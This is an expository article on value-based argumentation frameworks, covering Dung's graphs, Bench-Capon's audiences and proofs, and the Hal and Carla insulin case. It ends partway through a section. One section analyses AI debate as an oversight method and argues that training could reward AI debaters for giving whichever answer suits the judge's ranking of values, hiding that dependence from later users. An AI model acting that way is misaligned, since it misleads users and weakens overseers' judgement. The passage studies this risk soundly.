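# Value-based argumentation and the judging of debates about values

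## Debates that facts and logic do not settle

Value-based argumentation, which grew out of work on artificial intelligence and law, is a way of modelling disputes in which the parties disagree about what matters most. The model represents a dispute as a network of arguments, some of which count against others, and labels each argument with the value it serves, such as life, property, privacy or equality. Whether one argument defeats another then depends on how the people weighing the arguments rank those values. Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, published the standard version in a 2003 journal article, and he and others have since applied the approach to law, politics and ethics. Disagreements about values also arise in AI debate, a proposal for training AI systems by having two of them argue before a judge.

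Bench-Capon (2003), in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, uses a debate about taxes as an example. One side wants to raise taxes to promote social equality, and the other wants to lower them to promote enterprise. Each side accepts that the other's policy would have its predicted effect, and both think equality and enterprise are good. Neither side has made an error of fact or logic. They disagree about which good matters more, so the dispute remains unresolved until somebody chooses one over the other.

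In real arguments about tax, people who want a cut and people who want a rise usually also disagree about how much investment a cut would bring, or how far a rise would narrow the income gap, and evidence can change their minds on those points. Bench-Capon stipulates that the two sides agree on the facts, so they differ only in how they rank values. That seems fair, as long as one remembers that real disputes contain both kinds of disagreement and that separating them can take most of the effort.

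### Audiences, and why rational people still disagree

Bench-Capon took the idea from Chaïm Perelman, a philosopher with a background in jurisprudence who wrote *The New Rhetoric* with Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca. Perelman held that people always address an argument to an audience, and that its success depends on that audience as well as on the argument and the replies to it. He had courts in mind, where both parties to a lawsuit may argue soundly, each appealing to a different value, and the judge still has to decide. The judge can't prove that one argument should be preferred, but the choice isn't arbitrary. The judge is guided by the values that the legislature set out to protect, and has to give reasons that will convince the parties, other judges and the public.

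In Bench-Capon's models, an audience is a ranking of the values, together with whoever holds that ranking. Whether two people belong to the same audience depends only on whether they rank values such as equality and enterprise the same way, so a married couple can belong to different audiences.

A political party can defend one policy with different arguments for different audiences, as the British Conservatives did in the 1980s. Under Margaret Thatcher, they wanted deep cuts in income tax for high earners. At party conferences, where most of the audience were high earners, they could argue that people deserved to keep more of what they earned. Most voters did not pay the higher rates, so the party told them that the benefits would trickle down to everyone. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009), in *Abstract Argumentation and Values*, treat Thatcher's two re-elections as a sign that the second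 argument persuaded the country, though an election result is weak evidence for that.

Perelman describes disagreements that facts and logic do not settle, and the American philosopher John Searle gives a reason to expect them. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, quote a passage in which Searle imagines "perfectly rational agents operating with perfect information" and concludes that they would still disagree, because they may hold different values, each of which may be rationally acceptable. His explanation relies on what he called direction of fit. A belief about the present or the past has to fit the one actual world and its history, so enough information should settle a disagreement over beliefs, and letting wishes decide the matter is wishful thinking. Someone deciding what to do is trying to make the world fit a desire. The future could go many ways, and people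 may desire different futures without any of them being mistaken about the world. Preferring vanilla ice cream to chocolate may strike some people as strange, but it isn't irrational, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat a preference for equality over economic growth in the same way.

In their everyday example, Trevor and Katie are travelling to a conference in Paris. Trevor wants to fly because flying is quickest, and Katie wants to take the train because it is much pleasanter. Neither can deny the other's argument, but it is sensible to conclude that they should take the train because it is pleasanter, even though the plane is quicker. A rail strike would rule out the train, however much Katie values comfort. People choose according to their values among the options that the facts leave open.

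Someone who thinks there is one correct ranking of values will disagree with part of this. On that view, a person who puts enterprise first has made a mistake, much like getting a date wrong, and Searle's distinction does not disprove this. But the models require only that no observation or proof that both sides already accept shows which ranking is correct. That is true of many disputes, whether or not one ranking is correct.

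Courts offer some evidence that disputes that facts and logic do not settle are common among careful people. According to Atkinson and Bench-Capon, the US Supreme Court decided almost a fifth of its cases between 2000 and 2018 by five votes to four, with the minority publishing its reasons. The justices in a split case have the same facts and precedents. Some of those splits must come from different readings of a statute, so the figure is an upper limit on close disagreement over values.

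### Arguments as a graph

Studying such disputes formally requires a model of disputes in general. Phan Minh Dung, a computer scientist at the Asian Institute of Technology in Bangkok, supplied one in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). The paper starts from the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best, and aims to make it precise.

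Dung's model, which he calls an argumentation framework, has two parts. One is a set of arguments, written AR, and the other is a relation called *attacks* that holds between some of them. If attacks(A, B) holds, A counts against B. The framework can be drawn as a diagram, with arguments as points and attacks as arrows. Dung deliberately ignores the content and internal structure of the arguments, so the framework records only which arguments attack which.

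- A set S of arguments is *conflict-free* if no argument in S attacks an argument in S.
- An argument A is *acceptable* with respect to S if, for every B that attacks A, some member of S attacks B. The set S then defends A.
- S is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and every member of S is acceptable with respect to S.
- A *preferred extension* is an admissible set to which one can add no further arguments without losing admissibility.

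A preferred extension is a position that a person could hold in full. It doesn't contradict itself, it contains a reply to every attack on it, and it can't be enlarged without losing one of these properties. Dung proves that every framework has at least one, because the empty set is always admissible and every admissible set is contained in some preferred extension. In the worst case, the only preferred extension is the empty set, as when a framework consists of a single argument that attacks itself.

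Three arguments, invented here for illustration, form a chain. C is "cut income tax, because a cut will promote enterprise". B is "a cut will not promote enterprise, since investment did not move after the last one". A is "the investment figures after the last cut were wrong, and the corrected figures show a rise". A attacks B, and B attacks C. The conflict-free sets are the empty set, {A}, {B}, {C} and {A, C}. The set {B} is not admissible because B does not attack A, and {C} is not admissible because C does not attack B. The set {A, C} is admissible because nothing attacks A, and A defends C by attacking B. It is the only preferred extension, so A and C are accepted and B is rejected.

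A computer can do this for any graph without cycles (paths of arrows that return to their starting point). It accepts every argument that nothing attacks, deletes the arguments that the accepted ones attack, and repeats with what remains until nothing is left. Bench-Capon notes that the number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of attacks.

Now let D be "raise income tax, because a rise will promote equality", and suppose the framework contains only C and D. Nobody can both raise and cut the same tax, so C and D attack each other. Each argument defends itself by attacking back, so {C} and {D} are both admissible. The set {C, D} contains a conflict, so the framework has two preferred extensions, {C} and {D}. In Dung's example with the same structure, Richard Nixon was presumably not a pacifist because he was a Republican, but presumably was one because he was a Quaker. In both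 cases, the graph provides no basis for choosing between the arguments.

When there are several preferred extensions, a *credulous* reasoner accepts an argument that belongs to at least one of them, and a *sceptical* reasoner accepts only arguments that belong to all of them. Faced with C and D, the credulous reasoner may accept either, though not both together, and the sceptical reasoner accepts neither. Combining the two small graphs, so that A attacks B, B attacks C, and C and D attack each other, gives the preferred extensions {A, C} and {A, D}. Both reasoners accept A, the corrected figures, and reject B, but the dispute over the tax remains as open as before.

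Sometimes a further argument breaks the tie. In Dung's example, two speakers from warring countries argue over who is blocking negotiations. The first says that the other's government does not recognise his own, and the second replies that the refusal is mutual. These two arguments attack each other. The first speaker then adds that the other government is a terrorist one, which would justify his own side's refusal. This third argument attacks the second and nothing attacks the third, so the framework has a single preferred extension, which contains both of the first speaker's arguments. He therefore wins, at least until someone challenges the claim that the other government is terrorist.

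The trouble in the tax case comes from the loop. Bench-Capon proves that a finite framework in which no argument attacks itself can have two or more preferred extensions only if its graph contains a cycle of even length, and a two-way attack is the shortest such cycle. In larger graphs with cycles, it can also be hard to work out whether a credulous reasoner may accept a given argument. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every large graph.

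Ties over matters of fact do less harm. Suppose nobody knows whether some proposition P is true, but one good argument leads from P to Q and another leads from not-P to Q. The assertions of P and not-P attack each other, so there are two preferred extensions, and Q belongs to both. An opponent who denies Q can be forced to accept it whether they choose P or not-P, which Bench-Capon calls closer to coercion than to persuasion. P itself stays undecided, but investigation could settle it. Investigation would not settle the tax dispute, because both sides already agree on what each policy would do.

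One response is to require sceptical acceptance for arguments about what is true but only credulous acceptance for arguments about what to do. Bench-Capon and Atkinson grant that this shows there is a choice, but object that it gives no reason for choosing one way over another and no means of predicting someone's next choice from their earlier ones. For example, if someone has picked equality over enterprise in five budgets, credulous acceptance gives no basis for expecting them to do so again in the sixth.

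### Two AI systems and a judge

AI debate brings the same difficulty into the training of AI systems. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method because people train AI systems by judging their behaviour, and some tasks are too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two systems receive a question and each states an answer. The rules allow the answers to coincide, but the interesting case is when they are opposed. The systems then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One system's win is the other's loss, and training uses the verdict to push each system to raise its chance of winning. Once trained, a system can simply give its answer without a debate.

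The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, and the judge can learn things they could never have worked out alone. The proposal compares the judge to a beginner at the board game Go, who can't say which opening move is best but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score.

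Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali is ahead at first because it sounds warmer. The first system objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. This reply defeats the objection and puts Bali ahead again, as in the earlier chain of three arguments. But Bali's initial lead depended on the judge's preference for warmth, and the example explicitly assumes that the judge can rank any two destinations. Relying on the judge's ranking is harmless when the holiday is the judge's own, because that is the ranking that should count.

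Suppose two honest, skilled AI systems debate whether to raise taxes. They soon establish that a rise would promote equality and a cut would promote enterprise, and then neither has anything left to refute. On the same transcript, a judge who puts equality first gives the win to the system that argued for the rise, and a judge who puts enterprise first gives it to the other. Training on many such verdicts rewards both systems for giving the answer that suits the judge's ranking of these values. A user who later asks the question may get that answer with no sign that it reflects a ranking.

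The theory behind debate does not remove the problem. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play and a suitable judge limited to quick checks, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. In the proof, the judge is a fixed procedure H that takes the question and the debaters' statements and returns one bit. In the shortest version, the first debater wins if there is a statement x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every reply y. The right answer is therefore defined in terms of H. Two judges who rank values differently are different procedures, H₁ and H₂, so perfect play before each can lead to opposite answers without anyone making an error.

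Irving and colleagues discuss belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. They suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, giving better judges more weight, and training judges. These remedies all treat the judge's prior view as a fault to correct, but a judge who sincerely puts enterprise first may have no such fault, and a majority vote adopts whatever ranking of values most of the judges hold. Irving and colleagues also suggest that a system could argue that a question has no confident answer because the options, such as Bali and Alaska, are too dissimilar to compare. This helps when one person can't rank two options, but not when two people firmly rank them in opposite orders. They acknowledge that someone could trust debate for telling cats from dogs in a picture and still doubt it for complex moral questions, and they ask for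 experiments on value judgements. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), a language model judged the debates, and its prior beliefs played a significant role on subjective questions.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a follow-up to the proposal, predicts that people and cultures will still disagree about which actions are good even after they have had all the knowledge and time for thought they could want. When a question depends on such a disagreement, the paper recommends that the AI system choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or return the question to humans for more deliberation. It mostly discusses alignment with the values of one person rather than of groups, on the ground that this is already hard enough.

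That recommendation requires distinguishing conclusions that hold under every ranking of values from those that hold only under the judge's. A win or loss does not show this difference, and neither does Dung's graph, in which every attack counts equally for everybody. Bench-Capon's extension, the value-based argumentation framework, adds a value for each argument and a set of audiences. Some arguments in it are acceptable to every audience, including those that disagree about equality and enterprise.

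## How a ranking of values decides which attacks succeed

In Dung's framework, an attack always succeeds if the attacking argument stands. That works well for facts, because anyone who accepts that the trains are on strike has to drop the plan to go by train. It works less well for arguments about what to do. Bench-Capon's *Agreeing to Differ* (2002) gives the example of British academics who argue that universities need more money to maintain standards. The government replies that this would mean raising taxes, and considers that enough to defeat the argument. The academics accept that higher taxes count against their proposal, but they don't think this defeats it, because they care more about standards than about the benefits of keeping taxes unchanged.

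Bench-Capon distinguishes attack from defeat. The attacks between arguments are the same for every audience. An attack that succeeds is a defeat, and whether it succeeds depends on how the audience ranks the values of the two arguments.

### The framework and the rule of defeat

A value-based argumentation framework (VAF) has five parts, written (AR, attacks, V, val, P).

- AR is a finite set of arguments, and *attacks* is a relation between them, as in Dung's framework. No argument may attack itself.
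- V is a set of values with at least one member.
- val is a function that gives each argument exactly one value, the one that accepting the argument promotes or defends.
- P is the set of audiences, each of them a ranking of the values in V.

This is the 2003 definition. Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, published a year earlier, used a single ranking in place of P, the set of audiences. A set lets people with different priorities read the same graph. Three values allow six complete rankings and five allow 120, but P need not contain them all. Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that it may contain only the rankings held by a particular group, or only those that meet some condition.

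An argument x defeats an argument y for audience a if and only if x attacks y and a does not rank val(y) above val(x).

An attack therefore fails only when the audience prefers the attacked argument's value to the attacking argument's value. It succeeds if both arguments serve the same value or if the audience has never compared the two values. If an audience has no preferences, or if every argument in the dispute serves the same value, every attack succeeds and the VAF is just a Dung framework.

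The rule takes this form because there are different ways to object to an argument such as "cut income tax, because a cut will promote enterprise". An opponent could say that the economy isn't in the state the argument assumes, or that a cut won't promote enterprise. They could propose another policy that also promotes enterprise but rules out the cut. They could deny that enterprise is a good. Or they could say that a policy incompatible with the cut would promote something more important, such as equality. Only this last objection depends on how the audience ranks the values. Bench-Capon sets aside the denial that enterprise is a good by assuming that all parties accept all the values as goods. The proposal of another policy that promotes enterprise serves the same value as the argument it attacks, so under the rule it always succeeds if it survives attacks on itself. The first two objections,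 which dispute facts, need separate treatment.

Dung's other definitions carry over, with defeat in place of attack. A set of arguments is conflict-free for an audience if no member defeats another for that audience, and each audience has its own admissible sets and preferred extensions.

An audience can therefore accept both an argument and its attacker if the attack fails. This seems reasonable in the university example, where an academic can agree that there is a good case for leaving taxes alone and still hold that universities should get the money. In other cases it isn't reasonable, and whoever draws the graph has to take care. Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe Sarah, who won't be able to go on holiday if she buys a new car. If she prefers the holiday, she can ignore the argument for the car and keep driving her old one, but the same argument is decisive for Jeremy, a car enthusiast.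 If the graph has only one arrow, from the argument for the car to the argument for the holiday, the attack fails for Sarah and she accepts both arguments, although she can't do both. Adding an arrow in the other direction fixes this, because the argument for the holiday then defeats the argument for the car for Sarah, and she accepts only the holiday. Other researchers think careless drawing isn't the whole problem, and object that two arguments still conflict when an attack between them fails.

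The two arguments in the tax dispute also attack each other, because nobody can raise and cut the same tax. For an audience that puts equality first, the argument for the rise defeats the argument for the cut and the opposite attack fails, so the only preferred extension contains just the argument for the rise. For an audience that puts enterprise first, it contains just the argument for the cut. Ranking the two values therefore breaks the tie in Dung's graph, but a voter who hasn't decided between them still has two preferred extensions, because both attacks succeed.

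### Why each audience gets one position

Bench-Capon proves more generally that if no cycle of attacks consists only of arguments with the same value, each audience has exactly one preferred extension, and it contains at least one argument. The proof shows that the ranking makes at least one attack in every cycle fail.

Deleting every attack that fails for a given audience leaves an ordinary Dung framework in which every attack is a defeat, and its preferred extensions are the audience's preferred extensions. This framework has no cycles, given the assumption that every cycle in the original graph contains at least two values. Let v be the value in a cycle that the audience ranks lowest. Somewhere in the cycle, an argument serving v must attack an argument serving a different value, or the whole cycle would lie within v. The audience ranks that other value above v, so the attack fails and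 is deleted. Every original cycle therefore loses at least one attack, and deleting attacks can't create new cycles.

A finite graph without cycles must contain an argument that nothing attacks, since otherwise one could trace attackers backwards for ever without meeting the same one twice. That argument belongs in the preferred extension, which is therefore not empty. There can't be a second preferred extension, because that would require a cycle of even length. (The 2003 article refers to the wrong theorem at this step, apparently by a slip. Atkinson and Bench-Capon give the right one in their restatement.)

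The proof uses the lowest-ranked value in each cycle, so the audience must have ranked the values in that cycle. Bench-Capon's definition allows a ranking to have gaps, and the undecided voter illustrates the effect a gap can have.

The other condition, that no cycle lies within one value, also excludes some real cases. Suppose there is one dose of a drug and two patients who will each die without it. The arguments for treating each patient attack each other, but both serve life, so no ranking of life against other values can decide between them. If three arguments for the same value attack each other in a ring, an audience can't accept any of them. Bench-Capon thinks a cycle like this shows that something has gone wrong in the reasoning. He compares odd cycles to paradoxes, and says that people should resolve even cycles, which are dilemmas, before they put forward arguments that depend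 on them. In *Agreeing to Differ* he makes an exception for inescapable dilemmas, which he says rule out a rational resolution. The case of the two patients looks like one. To find cycles within one value, Bench-Capon and Dunne, in *Value Based Argumentation Frameworks*, suggest splitting the graph by value and checking each part, which a computer can do quickly.

When the conditions hold, finding what an audience accepts takes one more step than the procedure for Dung graphs without cycles. The extra step comes first and deletes the attacks that fail for the audience. The usual procedure then accepts every argument that nothing attacks, removes the arguments that these defeat, and repeats with the rest. Bench-Capon calls the repeated part EXTEND.

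Bench-Capon and Dunne explain why this procedure gives the right answer. An accepted argument either never had a defeater or had all its defeaters defeated by arguments accepted earlier, so the accepted set defends it. An argument removed as defeated can't belong to the set, because a member of the set defeats it. Since the graph has no cycles, each round accepts at least one argument, so the procedure ends.

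### Hal and Carla

Bench-Capon's main example is a legal puzzle that Jules Coleman discussed in *Risks and Wrongs* (1992) and George Christie took up in a 2000 book on legal argument. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident that isn't his fault. Before he collapses into a coma, he rushes to the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. She is out, but he goes in and takes some of her insulin. The question is whether he was justified and whether he owes Carla compensation.

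Coleman's position takes three arguments.

- A (life): Hal is justified, because a person may use other people's property to save their own life.
- B (property): It is wrong to infringe another person's property rights. B attacks A.
- C (property): If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights. C attacks B.

One audience ranks life above property, and another ranks property above life. For the life-first audience, B's attack on A fails, but C's attack on B succeeds because B and C both serve property. There are no other attacks, so this audience accepts A and C. For the property-first audience, B's attack on A succeeds, but C defeats B, so this audience also accepts A and C. Both audiences therefore conclude that Hal may take the insulin and must pay for it. Only the life-first audience would accept A without C.

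Christie doesn't want to insist on payment, so he adds another argument.

- D (life): Even if Hal were too poor to compensate Carla, he should be allowed to take the insulin, because nobody should die for being poor. D attacks C.

Christie's reason for the attack is that if a poor Hal would not have to pay, then Hal should not have to pay even when he can. That step is open to doubt, since many obligations fall only on people who can afford them. The graph shows only that D attacks C.

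For the life-first audience, B's attack on A fails again, so nothing defeats A or D. D defeats C, which leaves B undefeated, and the audience accepts A, B and D. It concludes that Hal was justified and owes nothing. For the property-first audience, D's attack on C fails, so nothing defeats C or D. C defeats B, which leaves A undefeated, and the audience accepts A, C and D. It concludes that Hal was justified and must pay. In Dung's framework, which has no values, D would defeat C, and B would then stand and defeat A. Hal's act would be unjustified because of D, the argument Christie made on his behalf.

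The life-first audience accepts both that it is wrong to infringe Carla's property rights and that Hal was justified. A lawyer might accept both, reasoning that Hal wronged Carla but had an adequate reason. It is less clear that most people reason this way. *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* (Bodanza and Freidin, 2023) reports a series of experiments in which people's acceptance of arguments departed from what these definitions imply.

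Suppose someone wants to resist Christie and insist on compensation. An obvious reply is to attack D.

- E (property): Poverty is no defence for theft, and the law prosecutes starving people who steal food. E attacks D, and A attacks E.

Adding E does not help the objector. For the life-first audience, E's attack on D fails and A defeats E, so the audience still accepts A, B and D. For the property-first audience, E defeats D, and the audience accepts A, C and E. But this audience already accepted C before E was added, because D's attack on C failed. The addition also illustrates the theorem. The five arguments now form a ring in which A attacks E, E attacks D, D attacks C, C attacks B and B attacks A. In Dung's framework, the only preferred extension of a ring of five is empty, so nobody could accept any of the arguments. Once an audience ranks the two values, some of the attacks fail and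 one non-empty position remains.

An argument that serves life has more effect.

- F (life): Hal is endangering Carla's life by using her insulin. F attacks A. C attacks F, because if Hal compensates Carla properly her life is not in danger.

The graph now has seven attacks.

| Attack | Value of attacker and of attacked | Life first | Property first |
|---|---|---|---|
| B on A | property, life | fails | succeeds |
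| C on B | property, property | succeeds | succeeds |
| D on C | life, property | succeeds | fails |
| E on D | property, life | fails | succeeds |
| A on E | life, property | succeeds | fails |
| F on A | life, life | succeeds | succeeds |
| C on F | property, life | fails | succeeds |

For the life-first audience, only D and F face no successful attack. D defeats C, the only defeater of B, and F defeats A, the only defeater of E, so this audience accepts B, D, E and F. For the property-first audience, nothing defeats C or E. C defeats B and F, E defeats D, and A is left with no defeaters, so this audience accepts A, C and E.

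So the people who put life first now deny that Hal was justified in saving his own life, and the people who put property first say that he was. This makes some sense, though it looks backwards, because only Hal's replacing what he took protects Carla. The life-first audience has accepted D, which excuses Hal from paying, so it can't also rely on payment to keep Carla safe. Even if C's attack on F succeeded for this audience, C wouldn't help, because D has already defeated it. The property-first audience insists that Hal pays, and the payment removes the danger to Carla.

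F also rules out Christie's position, which was to accept A without C, under either ranking. Anyone who answers F with C has to rank property above life, and then D no longer defeats C. People who say Hal was justified therefore have to accept that he owes compensation.

### Why facts rank first

People who tell this story usually add that Hal checked how much insulin Carla had before he took any. That gives one more argument.

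- G (fact): Carla has abundant insulin. G attacks F.

Bench-Capon treats fact as if it were a value and requires every audience to rank it above all other values. Otherwise, the life-first audience could rank life above fact, ignore G and go on accepting F, the argument that Hal should not take the insulin because doing so endangers Carla. But if she has plenty, leaving the insulin alone does not make her safer. An audience can choose to prefer life to property, but Bench-Capon calls denying the facts "wishful thinking".

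In the formal model, this is a restriction on P. Three values (fact, life and property) allow six rankings, but only two put fact first, so there are still just two audiences. A factual argument that stands always defeats the value arguments it attacks, and they can never defeat it. Ranking fact first also handles the objections to the tax cut that don't depend on how an audience ranks the other values. If investment didn't change after the last cut, and this shows that a new one won't promote enterprise, even an audience that ranks enterprise just below fact can't dismiss the objection, because promoting enterprise was the only reason for the cut.

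With G in the graph, the life-first audience starts by accepting D and G. D defeats C, and G defeats F. Nothing now defeats A or B, and A defeats E, so the audience accepts A, B, D and G. G therefore restores the position that Christie lost because of F. The property-first audience starts by accepting C, E and G, which together defeat B, D and F, and it ends with A, C, E and G. Both audiences agree that Hal was justified but still disagree about whether he must pay. In Dung's framework, which has no ranking, G would be the only acceptable argument, because the ring of five would remain after G defeated F.

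Bench-Capon's 2002 treatment of facts was more awkward. His graph had only two values, and he let a factual argument take whichever one the audience preferred. In his example Carla is a pharmacist, the objection is that other diabetics may depend on her stock, and the factual reply is that she has enough for any foreseeable demand. He gave the reply the value of life so that it would defeat the objection, which also served life. But a property-first audience could ignore a fact with that label whenever it attacked an argument about property. And if the label varied by audience, val would no longer be a fixed function. A separate value that everybody ranks first avoids both problems.

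The outcome also depends on which arguments are labelled as fact. F, that Hal is endangering Carla's life, is largely a factual claim, but Bench-Capon labels it life because its purpose is to protect her. If F were labelled fact instead, and G had not been raised, C's attack on F would fail for both audiences. The property-first audience would then accept C, E and F and reject A, which it had accepted before. Its verdict on Hal would be reversed, although its ranking of life and property had not changed.

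An opponent may also dispute the fact by arguing that Carla does not have enough insulin. The two factual arguments then attack each other, which makes a cycle within a single value, so the guarantee of one position for each audience no longer holds.

### The same case drawn another way

The 2002 paper also used Hal and Carla, but with a different graph. It starts with four arguments:

- necessity (life): a person may use other people's property to save their own life;
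- compensation (property): someone who infringes another's property rights should pay for it;
- poverty (life): Hal should be able to take the insulin even if he is too poor to pay;
- theft (property): starvation is not a recognised defence against a charge of theft.

Compensation attacks necessity, poverty attacks compensation, theft attacks poverty, and necessity attacks theft. These four arguments form a cycle in which the values of life and property alternate. For the life-first audience, the attacks by compensation and theft fail, so it accepts necessity and poverty. The property-first audience accepts compensation and theft. The two audiences therefore accept no argument in common, whereas in the 2003 version, which uses arguments A to E, both accept that Hal was justified.

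The 2003 ring of five is this cycle with the compensation argument split in two. In 2002, the demand for payment is a single argument, and it counts against Hal's taking the insulin. In 2003, B is the argument that infringing Carla's rights is wrong and C is the argument that payment puts this right, so payment counts in Hal's favour. Which graph is better depends on what "justified" means. The demand for payment attacks the argument for taking the insulin if "justified" means that Hal may take it without paying, but not if it means that he may take it whatever he owes afterwards.

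The 2002 paper then adds two arguments that promote the value of life. The first, that Hal is endangering Carla, attacks the necessity argument. The compensation argument attacks it, since replacing the insulin removes the danger. The second, that nobody should save their own life by endangering someone else's, attacks the poverty argument, and the necessity argument attacks it. Both audiences accept the compensation argument, the theft argument and the argument against endangering others, and both reject the necessity and poverty arguments. Only the life-first audience accepts the argument that Hal is endangering Carla. Bench-Capon concludes that Hal can take the insulin only if he is able to replace it. In the six-argument graph of 2003, the life-first audience rejects the compensation argument, and the only argument that both audiences accept is E, that poverty is no defence for theft.

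The 2003 article assumes throughout that the parties agree on which arguments to consider and which of these attack which others. This is a strong assumption to make about Hal and Carla, since Bench-Capon himself represented the case in two different ways within about a year.

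## What can be proved about acceptance by every audience or by some

When the graph of the insulin case includes G, the argument that Carla has plenty of insulin, people who put life first and people who put property first both accept that Hal was justified. Bench-Capon was looking for arguments like the one for Hal, because an opponent can't reject them by declaring different priorities. He sorts arguments by how many audiences accept them.

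- An argument is *objectively acceptable* if, for every audience in P, it belongs to every preferred extension for that audience.
- It is *subjectively acceptable* if, for at least one audience in P, it belongs to at least one preferred extension for that audience.
- It is *indefensible* if it is neither, so that no audience accepts it.

By definition, every objectively accepted argument is also subjectively accepted, because if all audiences accept it, some audience does. The phrase "only subjectively accepted" is clearer for an argument that some audiences accept and others reject. The word "objectively" can also mislead, because it means only that the audiences in P agree, and they could all agree on something false.

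### Three arguments and two values

Bench-Capon's smallest example has two values, red and blue. A promotes red, and B and C promote blue. A attacks B, and B attacks C. In Dung's framework, A defeats B, so C is accepted, and the only preferred extension is {A, C}.

An audience that puts red first accepts A and C. For an audience that puts blue first, A's attack on B fails and B defeats C, so it accepts A and B. Both audiences accept A, which makes it objectively acceptable. B and C are only subjectively acceptable, even though a sceptical reasoner using Dung's framework would accept C.

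An argument can also be objectively acceptable when it is in no preferred extension of Dung's framework. Suppose that C attacks A, so that the three arguments form a ring. Dung's framework now has only the empty preferred extension. For the red-first audience, C's attack on A fails and A defeats B, so the audience accepts A and C as before. For the blue-first audience, A's attack on B fails and B defends A by defeating C, so the audience accepts A and B. Both audiences accept A, so it is still objectively acceptable.

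This works only for audiences that have ranked red and blue. If an audience hasn't, all three attacks succeed and it accepts nothing, so A is objectively acceptable only if every audience in P has ranked the two values. Dunne and Bench-Capon, in *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems*, avoid this problem by defining an audience as a complete ranking of the values, and the results below use the same definition.

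Dunne and Bench-Capon also redraw the insulin case so that it contains this ring. They use four arguments:

- danger (life): Hal should not take the insulin, as he may be endangering Carla's life;
- necessity (life): Hal can take it, as otherwise he will die, and the threat to Carla is only potential;
- ownership (property): Hal must not take it, because it is Carla's;
- replacement (property): Hal must replace it once the emergency is over.

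Necessity attacks danger, ownership attacks necessity, and replacement attacks ownership. Necessity also attacks replacement because, as Christie argues, Hal would be right to save his life even if he could never replace the insulin. The life-first audience accepts necessity and ownership, and the property-first audience accepts necessity and replacement. Necessity is therefore objectively acceptable because both audiences accept it, ownership and replacement are only subjectively acceptable because one audience accepts each, and danger is indefensible because neither does. If the arguments had no values attached, nobody could accept any of the four.

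Nofal, Dunne and Atkinson prove in *Towards Average-Case Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation* that if no attack in the graph joins two arguments with the same value, every unattacked argument is objectively acceptable and every other argument is only subjectively accepted. An argument whose value ranks highest can be defeated only by an attacker with the same value, and here it has none. So an audience that ranks an attacked argument's value highest accepts that argument, while an audience that ranks its attacker's value highest accepts the attacker and rejects the argument. All audiences can therefore agree about an attacked argument only if the graph contains an attack between two arguments that share a value.

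If one party to the tax dispute appeals only to equality and the other only to enterprise, their audiences will never agree about any argument that somebody has attacked. They can agree only if one party appeals to the other's value, for example by arguing that the proposed tax rise would do little for equality.

### Chains, and where a line of argument stops

Trying every ranking of the values would be tedious in larger graphs, but Bench-Capon found that for many arguments one can determine the status from the graph by counting.

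An *argument chain* is a sequence of arguments that all serve the same value, in which each argument after the first is attacked only by the one before it. Because the arguments share a value, attacks within a chain always succeed. An audience that accepts the first argument therefore accepts all the odd-numbered arguments and rejects the even-numbered ones. If an argument outside the chain defeats the first one, the audience accepts the even-numbered arguments instead.

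The status of an argument x can be found by working backwards from K₁, the chain with value v₁ that ends in x. If an argument with another value attacks the first argument of K₁, that attacker is the last argument of a chain K₂ with value v₂, and so on. The sequence K₁, K₂, …, Kₙ is a *line of argument* for x, and it stops when the next chain back would repeat a value.

Stopping there is safe because arguments further back can't change the status of x. Suppose that x serves life, that an argument serving property attacks it, and that a second argument serving life attacks the property argument. If an audience ranks life above property, the attack on x fails, whether or not the property argument is defeated. If it ranks property above life, the attack on the property argument fails. Either way, the second life argument can't change the status of x. The same holds for longer lines, because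 a distant argument can influence x only if each value on the way back from x outranks the one before it, and a repeated value would have to outrank itself.

Bench-Capon's parity theorem covers graphs in which every argument has at most one attacker and no cycle lies within a single value.

- x is objectively acceptable if it has an odd position in K₁ and every later chain in the line has an even number of arguments.
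- x is indefensible if it has an even position in K₁ and every later chain has an even number of arguments.
- x is only subjectively accepted if any later chain has an odd number of arguments.

To prove this for any ranking, we can walk back from K₁, moving to the next chain only if its value outranks that of the current one. Let Kₘ be the last chain this walk reaches. Its first argument either has no attacker or has one with a lower-ranked value, so nothing defeats it and the audience accepts it.

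Suppose that every chain after K₁ is even. If Kₘ is K₁, the audience has already accepted the first argument of K₁. Otherwise the last argument of Kₘ has an even position, so the audience rejects it, and it can't defeat the first argument of Kₘ₋₁. The audience therefore accepts that first argument, and the same step repeats down to K₁. The audience accepts the first argument of K₁ whatever its ranking, so the status of x depends only on whether its position is odd or even.

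Now suppose that some later chain is odd, and let Kⱼ be the one nearest to K₁. An audience that ranks v₁ highest accepts the first argument of K₁. Another audience ranks the values from v₁ to vⱼ in ascending order, with vⱼ above all other values. This audience accepts the first argument of Kⱼ and, because the chain is odd, also the last, which defeats the first argument of the chain in front. Any chain between Kⱼ and K₁ is even, so when its first argument is defeated, its last argument is accepted and defeats the first argument of the next chain. This continues until the first argument of K₁ is defeated. The two audiences give x opposite statuses, so x is only subjectively accepted.

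In the ring of A, B and C, the line for A is A followed by the blue chain B, C. That chain has two members, so A is objectively acceptable. The lines for B and C both end with the red chain A, which has one member, so B and C are only subjectively acceptable.

Which arguments are accepted in a ring of four can depend on the values assigned to them. Suppose W attacks X, X attacks Y, Y attacks Z and Z attacks W. In Dung's framework, this ring always has the same two preferred extensions, {W, Y} and {X, Z}.

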